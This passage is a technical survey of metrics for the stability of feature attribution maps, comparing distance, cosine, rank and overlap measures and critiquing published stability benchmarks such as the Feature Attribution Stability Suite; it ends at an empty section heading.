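The doubling is the largest of the three changes by Euclidean distance, even though every feature keeps its share, sign and rank. It does not affect cosine similarity or the normalised L1 distance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also removes overall size, by scaling the scores to sum to one before comparing them. For signed maps, dividing by the sum of the absolute scores is safer, because the scores in a map such as (5, −5) sum to zero.

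The rank correlations don't change with the flip, because −1 is still the lowest score, even though the flip turns evidence for the class into evidence against it. Taking absolute values first would stop every measure in the table from detecting the flip, since (3, 2, −1) would become (3, 2, 1) again. In a weight-randomisation check by Yeh and colleagues, taking absolute values also had the effect described earlier, raising the rank correlation between gradient maps from 0.17 to 0.57.

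Euclidean distance mixes magnitude change with directional change. If the length of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, then

distance² = (length of a − length of b)² + 2 × length of a × length of b × (1 − cosine).

For the doubling, the first term is 14 and the second is 0. For the swap and the flip, the first term is 0, and the second is 2 for the swap and 4 for the flip. A tester who reports the two lengths and the cosine therefore gives readers all the information in the distance and also shows which kind of change occurred.

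Krishna and colleagues pick the top features by absolute score and define three stricter versions of top-k overlap. Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign, rank agreement counts only those in the same position, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both. They compared LIME with KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, on the super-pixels of photographs. Top-k overlap was 0.95, sign agreement 0.92, rank agreement 0.85 and signed rank agreement 0.82, so the stricter definitions alone lowered the result by up to 0.13.

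The overlap also depends on k. The swap gives an overlap of 0 for k = 1 but 1 for k = 2. Two random rankings of n features have an average overlap of k/n, which can be high. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on criminal records with seven features, where random rankings would overlap by 0.71 on average and always by at least 0.6.

SSIM, whose formula appears above with the weight-randomisation check, is the only measure in the table that uses the position of the scores. For the table, it is calculated with the three scores as one patch and without the small constants. Doubling the map lowers each of the formula's two fractions to 0.8 and SSIM to 0.64, so the doubling counts as a larger change than the flip under SSIM, as it does under Euclidean distance.

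SSIM's advantage over cosine similarity is that it can take account of how far a highlight moves. If a map highlights a single pixel and the highlight moves to another, the cosine similarity is 0 whether the new pixel is adjacent or on the other side of the image. SSIM is higher for the short move because fewer patches change.

### Change relative to the input

A large change in the map is more worrying when the input has hardly changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore divide the distance between two maps by the distance between the inputs. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio near the input x:

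L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

Here φ(x) is the attribution map for x, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Categorical features, such as the type of a criminal charge, can't change by a small amount, so for these Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over nearby examples in the test set. They don't consider any value of L(x) ideal in general, and use L(x) only to compare methods.

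The maximum is hard to find. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with 200 runs of each attribution method except LIME and SHAP, which are slower and were run only 40 times. A search with fewer runs tends to find a smaller maximum, which makes the method look more stable. This bias favoured LIME and SHAP, so it worked against the paper's conclusion that methods like these are less stable than gradient methods.

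Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Max-sensitivity can never exceed r times the local Lipschitz constant for the same neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues prefer it because the Lipschitz constant can be infinite. The function ReLU(x) has a gradient of 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. For inputs of −0.001 and 0.001, the ratio of the change in gradient to the distance between the inputs is 1/0.002 = 500, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach zero. Max-sensitivity is 1 however close they are. A tester can estimate it by sampling random inputs within the distance r, although a sample can miss the worst case.

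Both measures depend on the scale of the scores, which makes them easy to manipulate. If a small change in the input turns the map (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1), the distance is 1.41. A developer who divides all the method's scores by 100 lowers it to 0.014, although the same two features still swap places. Infidelity with a fitted scaling factor doesn't detect the rescaling, because the factor multiplies the scores by 100 again. Dividing the distance by the length of the original map prevents this manipulation, since the result is 0.38 in both cases.

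The model's scale has a similar effect. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad and of C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous data. The limit is the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the method adds to the input. More noise therefore lowers the limit, and multiplying a network's logits by 10 raises it tenfold without changing the predicted classes.

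Smoothing can also improve a map. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging a method's maps over nearby inputs gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the average of the original method's max-sensitivity at those inputs. Under further conditions, smoothing also lowers infidelity. On handwritten digits, it lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, it left the max-sensitivity of gradient times input unchanged at 1.15. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between describing the model at one input and describing it over a neighbourhood, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. Averaging maps that point in different directions also produces a shorter map, so part of the improvement can come from this shrinkage unless the tester divides by the map's length.

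### Relative stability

A model can also assign two similar inputs to the same class in different ways. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, describe a small network that separates two rings of points. When points were moved slightly, they kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representation of some of them resembled that of the other class. A faithful map should change here, but measuring stability with the local Lipschitz constant would treat that change as a fault.

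Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the change in the map with three other changes. All three measures have the same numerator, the relative change in the map:

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖,

where the division is separate for each feature. The denominators differ:

- Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖.
- Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in the values of a hidden layer.
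- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

Each measure is the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and its denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the measures' names.

For the swap from (3, 2, 1) to (2, 3, 1), the relative changes are 1/3, −1/2 and 0, so the numerator is 0.60. If the input changes by 1%, the hidden layer by 30% and the logits by 0.5, relative input stability is 60, relative representation stability is 2 and relative output stability is 1.2. The map seems to change too much for such a small change in the input, but its relative change is only twice that of the hidden layer.

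Shrinking every score no longer improves the result, because the numerator stays the same. But dividing feature by feature exaggerates changes in very small scores. A change from (3, 2, 0.01) to (3, 2, 0.03) has a numerator of 2, more than three times that of the swap, although the only score that changed is negligible. The ratio is also undefined when a score is exactly zero, as it is for every black pixel under gradient times input. Dividing the whole difference by the length of the original map avoids both problems.

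Relative output stability also depends on the scale of the output, because it divides by the absolute change in the output. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the gradient's relative change the same but makes its relative output stability look ten times better.

Even with these corrections, a good result can mean that the model is erratic. If a tiny change to the input alters the hidden layer a great deal, the denominator is large and any map scores well, including a random one. Relative representation stability helps show whether the method or the model caused a change in the map. Relative input stability suits someone who only needs to know whether the explanation will hold for a slightly different input.

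### The case for direction

Cosine similarities can be compared between methods without rescaling, even if one method's scores sum to a probability and another's have no fixed total. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, to compare maps from repeated training runs, so that differences in overall scale don't count as differences in the explanation. For maps scaled to a length of 1, cosine distance equals half the squared Euclidean distance.

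In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) study attacks that alter an image imperceptibly so that its attribution map changes but the predicted class doesn't. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kendall correlation between the two maps, but they can't train a network directly to keep it high, because it jumps when two features swap ranks. Earlier defences kept the L1 distance between the maps small instead. Wang and Kong show three altered images whose maps are all the same L1 distance from the original map but have very different Kendall correlations with it.

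Their theorem says that a higher cosine similarity implies a higher expected Kendall correlation. It compares two maps, X and X′, with a reference map Y, under these assumptions:

1. All the scores in X and X′ are zero or positive.
2. The scores in Y are random and positive.
3. A series of steps leads from X to X′, and each step either exchanges two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1.
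4. The cosine similarity with Y never rises during these steps.

The expected Kendall correlation between X and Y is then at least as high as the one between X′ and Y. The expectation is an average over all the reference maps Y that meet the fourth condition.

The theorem is only about the average, so the result can fail for a single reference map even when all the steps follow the rules. Let Y be (3, 2, 1) and X the swapped map (2, 3, 1). Shrinking the last score gives (2, 3, 0.1), and then shrinking the middle one gives X′ = (2, 0.2, 0.1). The cosine similarity with Y falls at each step, from 0.93 to 0.90 to 0.86, but Kendall correlation rises from 0.33 to 1 because the last map ranks the features in the same order as Y.

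The assumptions also limit where the theorem applies. It doesn't cover signed maps, an omission Wang and Kong justify by noting that people often take absolute values. Their proof in effect treats any two features as equally likely to have the higher score in Y, which is unrealistic for photographs with the object in the centre. They also assume that a suitable series of steps exists, and in simulations with up to ten features they found one at least 80% of the time.

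Experiments suggest that training for higher cosine similarity usually raises Kendall correlation too. Wang and Kong added a term to the training objective that rewards high cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients maps for the original and the altered image. Across three training schemes and three datasets, Kendall correlation under attack rose in eight of nine cases. With one scheme it rose from 0.26 to 0.66 on pictures of clothes, but with another it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on handwritten digits.

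Cosine similarity also allows guarantees that cover every small change to an input x, while sampling covers only the changes the tester tries. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average a method's maps over random inputs around x, which limits how far the averaged map can move when x changes. If the averaged map has length H and can move by at most s, their formula guarantees a cosine similarity of at least H/√(H² + s²).

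That formula gives the cosine after a movement at right angles to the map, but a movement that also shortens the map can lower the cosine further. The lowest possible cosine is √(1 − s²/H²), provided s is smaller than H. For s = 0.6H, this is 0.80, compared with 0.86 from the earlier formula.

### What cosine similarity misses

The cosine similarity between two maps depends mostly on the largest scores. Suppose a map gives one feature a score of 10, four features a score of 1 and four others a score of 0, and a small change to the input swaps the scores of the two groups of four. The cosine similarity is 100/104 = 0.96, but the top-5 overlap is 0.2. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten features. They would see four new features in a top-five list, but a tester who reported only the cosine would call the map stable.

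Top-k overlap has the opposite weakness, because it can fall sharply when the scores barely change. A change from (3, 1.01, 1) to (3, 1, 1.01) lowers the top-2 overlap to 0.5, although the scores are almost the same. Overlap and rank correlation can also give different impressions of the same maps. When Wang and Kong (2024) attacked a normally trained network, the top-k overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.47 and the Kendall correlation was 0.17. Smoothing raised the overlap only slightly, to 0.53, but more than doubled the correlation, to 0.38.

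Cosine similarity also does not measure differences in overall size, which are informative when a method's scores sum to the change in output, as in the earlier example of two loan applications. Wang and Kong (2022) accept that magnitude matters here. If all the scores are positive and the output for the reference input is zero, the output is at least as large as the length of the map, so a longer map goes with a higher score for the class. Keeping the map's direction constant does not protect the prediction, so they combine their cosine term with a standard defence against attacks on the predicted class.

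Another objection to cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to every score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested measures that match neurons to the concepts they respond to. Adding 1 to every activation made cosine similarity's success rate collapse but did not affect the other measures. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before calculating the cosine.

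This advice doesn't apply to signed attribution maps, where zero means a feature made no contribution. Subtracting 2 from every score in (3, 2, 1) gives (1, 0, −1). The Pearson correlation between the two maps is 1, although the second feature has lost its effect and the third now counts against the class. Their cosine similarity is 0.38. Pearson correlation is also erratic when all the scores are nearly equal, as Wang and Kong (2022) point out. The maps (1.01, 1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1, 1.01) have a Pearson correlation of −1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

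Maps without negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, as RISE's maps did in the weight-randomisation check. If the scores in two maps with many features are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, taking absolute values raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.64. A tester should therefore compare the measured similarity with the cosine similarity between maps of unrelated inputs, or between maps with shuffled scores.

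Direction is better for comparing methods whose scores have different units. A comparison of maps from a single method should also report the ratio of their lengths, which is 2 for the doubling and 1 for the swap and the flip. Any comparison should include top-k overlap if users will see only a short list of features.

### How much of the change is noise?

For methods that use random sampling, the noise floor is the typical change between repeated runs on the same input. If altering the input changes the map by no more than this, the tester has no evidence that the alteration affected the explanation.

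If the noise in each run is independent and equally strong for both inputs, average squared distances add up:

(observed distance)² = (real change)² + (distance between repeated runs)².

Suppose two runs on the same input typically lie 0.8 apart, and runs on the original and the altered input lie 1.0 apart. The real change is then √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. For maps with many features, dividing the observed cosine similarity by the similarity between repeated runs gives a similar correction. If these are 0.81 and 0.90, the corrected similarity is about 0.90. Averaging each map over several runs reduces the noise directly.

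*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, sets limits for repeated runs on the same prompt with different seeds and sample sizes. The cosine similarity must be at least 0.99, the rank correlation at least 0.95, the top-3 overlap at least 0.80, and the Euclidean distance at most 10% of the second map's length. The paper presents these thresholds as practical choices for its own experiments. The distance limit is stricter than the cosine limit, since two maps that meet it always have a cosine of at least 0.995. When a pair fails the distance limit, the cosine still shows whether the size or the direction changed.

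Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run a method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. The separability of two features with distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

The separability of two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A map is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among its top k features has a separability above a chosen threshold.

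Suppose the average scores are (3, 2, 1) and each score is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Neighbouring features then have a separability of 0.81, so the whole ranking counts as stable at a threshold of 0.8, but a single run still puts two neighbours in the wrong order about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, separability falls to 0.55, the error rate rises to 24%, and even the order of the top two features is unreliable.

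Conti and colleagues compared methods on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of the heart-disease inputs and for 96% to 100% of the inputs in each of the other three datasets. On one dataset, DiCE, which searches for altered inputs that change the prediction, tied with random scores for 82% of the inputs.

Separability describes single runs, so it can understate the reliability of an average over many runs. With a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.14, so averages of 3, 2 and 1 are almost certainly in the right order. Separability also can't detect a map that is wrong in the same way on every run. For example, an edge detector uses no sampling, so any two features with different scores would be perfectly separable.

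Noise can come from training as well. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained a French language model 200 times with different random seeds to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies didn't differ significantly, and used only texts that all of them classified the same way. They then compared two measures:

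- The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variance of the average scores across words by the average variance of each word's score across models.
- The correlation with the mean explanation compares each model's map with the average map of other models.

Suppose two models give the maps (4, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 0), while another two give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0). Both pairs average (3, 2, 1), and every score is 1 away from its average, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same for both pairs, but only the first two models rank the words in the same order. The correlation with the mean map reflects this difference, as it is 1 for both maps in the first pair and 0.65 for both in the second. However, it doesn't reflect the fact that every score in the first pair differs by 2 between the models. Bogaert and colleagues therefore use the correlation to compare settings and plot the spread of each word's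 scores to examine individual texts.

The reliability index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* applies one formula to several sources of change, including input noise, redundant features, model updates and the passage of time:

index = 1 / (1 + average distance between the original map and the changed maps).

An index of 1 means no change. The index uses an average instead of a maximum, so a single extreme case affects it less than it affects max-sensitivity. With Euclidean distance, however, the index has the same weakness, because shrinking the scores moves it closer to 1. For the swap, dividing all the scores by 100 raises the index from 0.41 to 0.99.

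With cosine distance, the index for the swap is 0.93 at any scale, but the index can never fall below 1/3 because cosine distance is at most 2. The paper's proofs also require a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and cosine distance violates it. The angle between the two maps obeys it, and is 22° for the swap and 31° for the flip.

The index doesn't subtract the noise floor either. If repeated runs on an unchanged input already lower a method's index to 0.80, and altering the input lowers it to 0.75, the average distance has risen only from 0.25 to 0.33. In that case, most of the apparent unreliability comes from the method's own sampling, and taking more samples would reduce it.

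## Which metrics show that an explanation has kept its meaning?

A change in an attribution map that exceeds the noise floor is a fault only if the explanation should have stayed the same. Semantic stability states when it should: an explanation should keep the same features in the same roles when a change leaves the input's meaning and the model's decision intact. A test of semantic stability therefore has three conditions:

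1. The edit preserves the meaning of the input.
2. The model makes the same decision before and after the edit.
3. The tester matches each feature with its counterpart in the edited input before comparing the maps.

If the tester shifts or rotates a picture x, they should undo that change in the new map before comparing it with the original. If T is the shift or rotation and T⁻¹ undoes it, this means comparing φ(x) with T⁻¹φ(Tx), using only the area visible in both pictures. For example, suppose a row of five pixels has the map (0, 3, 2, 0, 0), and the tester shifts the picture one pixel to the right. A method that follows the object perfectly now gives (0, 0, 3, 2, 0). Compared pixel by pixel, the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.46 and a top-1 overlap of 0. Shifting the second map back by one pixel raises both to 1. Rotating a map back blurs it slightly, which lowers the similarity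 of fine maps. The tester can measure this effect by rotating the original map forwards and back, then comparing the result with the original.

Paraphrases raise the same problem. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, used LIME to explain how a text classifier labels descriptions of symptoms. In one description they changed "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots". "Vomit" had ranked third with a score of 0.35, and "puked" also ranked third, with 0.34. The replacement played the same role, but a measure that compares spellings counts one feature as lost and another as new. The two lists of top six words share three words by spelling, or four if "vomit" and "puked" count as the same feature.

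### When should an explanation change?

If an edit changes the predicted class and the tester always explains the predicted class, the maps before and after the edit are for different target scores. Suppose a linear model has the logits 3x₁ − x₂ for one class and −3x₁ + x₂ for the other. The gradients are (3, −1) and (−3, 1), so their cosine similarity is −1. Both maps are correct, and a method that returned the same map for both classes would be wrong.

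*Contrast-CAT* (2025) looks for this fault in text classifiers by calculating the Kendall correlation between maps for different classes. Raw attention, attention rollout and a variant of LRP had correlations close to 1 on every dataset, so their maps hardly depend on the class. Six other methods, including the one the paper proposes, had much lower correlations and passed the test.

A model can keep the same predicted class while changing how it reaches that decision, as the earlier example with two rings of points showed. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a two-class model guessing at random would keep its answer half the time. Ju and colleagues built a model whose evidence they could see without an attribution method. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the other classified the sentence from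 those words alone. The researchers then replaced 10% of the words with synonyms chosen to change the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted class.

The words selected before and after the edits had an average F1 score of only 0.32, where 1 means the selections were identical. In 32% of the sentences, the two selections had no words in common, even counting synonyms as matches. Replacing 20% of the words raised this share to just over half. Because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst edits, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase has this effect. They recommended testing on models that resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

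In December 2025, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, proposed a stricter condition. An altered input x̃ counts as similar to x only if it is close to x and the model gives both nearly the same logit F for the originally predicted class y:

abs(F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)) ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

One stability score is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution maps of similar inputs. Finding these inputs involves training a separate image generator for each picture. Random noise was a poor substitute because, in one example, changing each value by at most 0.05 altered the predicted class about half the time.

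Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three image datasets, with accuracies of 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10. Their score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models, whereas an older sensitivity measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the accurate CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the inaccurate one. The researchers take the constant order as a sign that their score measures the method and not the model. But the score uses Euclidean distance, which depends on the scale of the attribution scores, so a method with small attribution scores could come first for any model.

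The limit on the logit was also loose. With δ = 5, the value in the published examples, the odds of the predicted class can change by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same. The training objective as printed penalises a generated image whose logit has fallen by less than δ, which pushes the logit away from its original value. Matching outputs is still a useful idea because it excludes many cases where the model's prediction has clearly changed.

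### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

The most extensive test with a prediction filter appeared in April 2026. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compare Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on ResNet-50, two other convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the transformer ViT-B/16. They use about 70,000 pictures from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. Each picture is altered in five ways:

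- a rotation by 15 degrees;
- a horizontal shift by 20 pixels;
- a 50% increase in brightness;
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15;
- JPEG compression at quality 40.

The three datasets, four networks, four methods and five alterations give 240 conditions. In each one, the Suite keeps only the pairs of pictures for which the network's top class is unchanged, and reports the share it keeps as the retention rate. It then calculates three scores for each pair:

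- SSIM, after min-max scaling each map;
- the Spearman correlation ρ, rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2 so that it lies between 0 and 1;
- the Jaccard index of the 100 highest scores, which is the number of positions that both maps include divided by the number that at least one includes.

The composite score is the average of the three.

| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rescaled rank correlation, ImageNet | Jaccard, ImageNet | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
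|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM has the highest composite score in all twelve combinations of dataset and network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network, and that rotations and shifts disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise do.

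Separate scores are more informative than the composite, but the rescaled rank correlation needs careful reading because 0.5 means no relation. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.60 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21, LIME's 0.58 to 0.16 and Grad-CAM's 0.97 to 0.93. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, but a correlation of 0.16 does not support that description.

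SSIM can be high for unrelated maps. When a map has a few extreme scores, min-max scaling squeezes the others into a narrow band. If the scores in two unrelated patches have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.02, the constants in the Suite's formula alone produce an SSIM of 0.53. This may explain part of the gap between Integrated Gradients and LIME, whose large uniform patches vary more in brightness.

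### How many pictures passed the filter?

The two published tables of retention rates contradict each other. In the table by alteration, the highest rates across all networks and datasets are 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression. No dataset could therefore average more than about 41% over the five alterations, but the table by dataset lists 63.3% for ImageNet.

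The rates for each network, given in the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, explain most of the conflict. The 63.3% is the ImageNet average for rotation and noise alone, and including the other three alterations lowers it to about 25%. In the table by alteration, the average for rotation is too low. The 30.9% given there is the average with ImageNet counted as zero, and including the ImageNet rates raises it to 49%.

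The near-zero rates are a larger problem. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.1% of the pictures kept their class after the shift, the brightness change or the compression. A network that picked one of the 1,000 classes at random would keep the class about as often. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar blame the shift's low rate on the black strip it leaves at the edge. But that strip covers 9% of the picture, and the rotation turns 10% black in the corners, yet 36% to 68% of the ImageNet pictures kept their class after rotation. A fault in the software seems more likely than such extreme sensitivity to a small shift.

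A rate below 0.1% also leaves fewer than 40 of 40,000 ImageNet pictures, but the paper gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs in any condition. The averages by dataset give these nearly empty conditions the same weight as the full ones. They also differ from the supplement, where Grad-CAM's ImageNet results average 0.79 to 0.83 for the four networks, compared with 0.72 in the main table.

It is safer to use only rotation and noise, because they left enough pictures. The next table shows the supplement's composite scores, averaged over the four networks.

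| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM still leads in every case. On CIFAR-10, only Grad-CAM was clearly less stable under rotation than under noise, so rotation is not always more disruptive.

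### Is Grad-CAM really the most stable method?

The Suite compares the maps without turning them back after a rotation. A 15-degree rotation moves a typical pixel in a 224 × 224 picture by about 22 pixels. Most scores in an Integrated Gradients map are then compared with scores for a different part of the object, so even a perfect method would do badly. Grad-CAM is affected less because its maps for the three convolutional networks have only 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so most of the picture moves by less than one cell. Much of Grad-CAM's lead under rotation could therefore come from the failure to realign the maps.

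Grad-CAM also leads under noise, by 0.88 to 0.67 on ImageNet, even though noise doesn't move anything in the image. Its coarse maps help here in another way, because each cell summarises a large area in which small disturbances partly cancel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare this effect to a filter that removes fine detail. A fairer test would average the Integrated Gradients maps over the same 7 × 7 grid and undo the rotation before comparing the methods again. When Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps in their localisation test, most of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared. Nobody has yet run the corresponding test for stability.

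Only the ImageNet results concern decisions that the networks learned to make. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the explanation of a picture of a frog may concern any of those classes. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attached a new layer with 80 outputs and did not train it. They argue that this is harmless because the same layer processes both pictures in a pair. This makes the comparison between the two maps consistent, but the "decision" that the filter preserves has no meaning. An untrained layer may also assign most pictures to the same few classes, making a high retention rate easy to achieve.

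The filter also causes different networks to be scored on different sets of pictures. After rotation, it keeps 68% of the ImageNet pictures for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 36% for ViT-B/16. Comparisons between attribution methods don't have this problem, because which pictures are kept depends only on the network and the alteration.

The Suite's results support a narrower claim than its headline. They show that Grad-CAM's coarse maps change least when a user compares them without realignment. That matters to someone who looks at heatmaps side by side, but it does not establish that Grad-CAM best preserves the roles of the features. The Suite doesn't test cosine similarity, so it can't show how a directional measure would have ranked the methods.

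### Small changes to network traffic

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, August 2026) does include cosine similarity. It uses TreeSHAP, a fast way of calculating SHAP scores for tree models, to explain models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of the network traffic. The models are all built from decision trees rather than neural networks: a single tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and XGBoost (which adds up trees that correct one another's errors).

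The test starts from 100 traffic records, half of them attacks. Tolay changes nine continuous features, such as the data rate, by random amounts on the scale of 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). An altered record counts only if the predicted class stays the same and the probability of an attack changes by at most 0.05, which is a stricter filter than the Suite's. The table gives the medians over 463 to 480 accepted pairs per model.

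| Model | Top-5 Jaccard | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Normalised L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.9998 | 0.037 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.109 |

For XGBoost, the cosine similarity suggests almost no change and the other columns suggest a noticeable one, but the difference is smaller than it looks. A Jaccard index of 0.67 means that two top-5 lists share four of the six distinct features they contain, so their overlap as a share of k is 0.8. In a typical pair, one of the five leading features changed.

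Cosine similarities also crowd together near 1, which can make a change in direction look smaller than it is. When Tolay raised the size of the alterations from 0.5% to 2% of the interquartile range, XGBoost's median cosine fell only from 0.998 to 0.995, while the L1 change rose from 0.077 to 0.138. Converted to angles, those cosines are 3.4° and 5.9°. The angle grew by a factor of 1.7 and the L1 change by 1.8, so the directional measure responded about as much as the L1 change did.

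For attacks, the measures disagree in the opposite way. Averaged over the records, the decision tree's top-5 Jaccard was 0.87 for both attacks and harmless traffic. Its cosine similarity was 0.999 for harmless traffic but 0.909 for attacks, and its L1 change was 0.05 for harmless traffic but 0.28 for attacks. The same features stayed in the top five about as often, but their shares or signs changed much more for attacks. A tester who looked only at the top-5 list would have missed this, and because Tolay ranks features by absolute score, the list cannot show a change of sign.

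The comparison between models is less reliable. By default, TreeSHAP explains log-odds for XGBoost but probabilities for the other two models. If the probability of an attack falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.9, a much larger relative change. This difference could account for part of XGBoost's apparent instability. Tolay also assumes that such small changes to the traffic preserve its meaning, which is plausible but untested.

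### Changes to the model

Semantic stability can also apply when the model changes but the input does not. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, study networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They first train only the output layers of three networks and then fine-tune deeper layers too. All three networks classified 2,430 of the 3,354 test images correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and they compare the two sets of maps for only these images. Every network is therefore tested on the same images, which the Suite did not ensure.

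The main measure scales each map to between 0 and 1, marks every point with a score above 0.2, and calculates the Jaccard index of the two marked areas. The table also includes the Pearson correlation between the maps. LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

| Network | Area overlap, LayerCAM | Area overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
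|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the second most stable. With Grad-CAM++, these two networks swap places. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. They conclude that a claim about stability must name the attribution method. The supplementary results of the Stability Suite support this conclusion. Under noise on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 was the most stable of the four networks with Integrated Gradients and the least stable with Grad-CAM.

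The choice of measure had an even larger effect. For both attribution methods, ranking the three networks by correlation exactly reverses their order by area overlap, moving ResNet50V2 from last to first. Area overlap depends heavily on how much of the picture the map covers. If a highlighted area shrinks to half its size without moving, the overlap falls to 0.5. If two unrelated maps each cover a random 80% of the picture, their overlap is about 0.67. The spread of ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps changed more than any other network's, which probably contributed to their low overlap.

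We also can't tell from the data whether the drift was a fault. Fine-tuning is meant to change what a network uses, and it raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the networks separate the classes, from about 0.97 to above 0.99. Correct answers before and after don't establish that a network used the same evidence both times, as the experiment by Ju and colleagues showed.

### Does the prediction survive when features are added?

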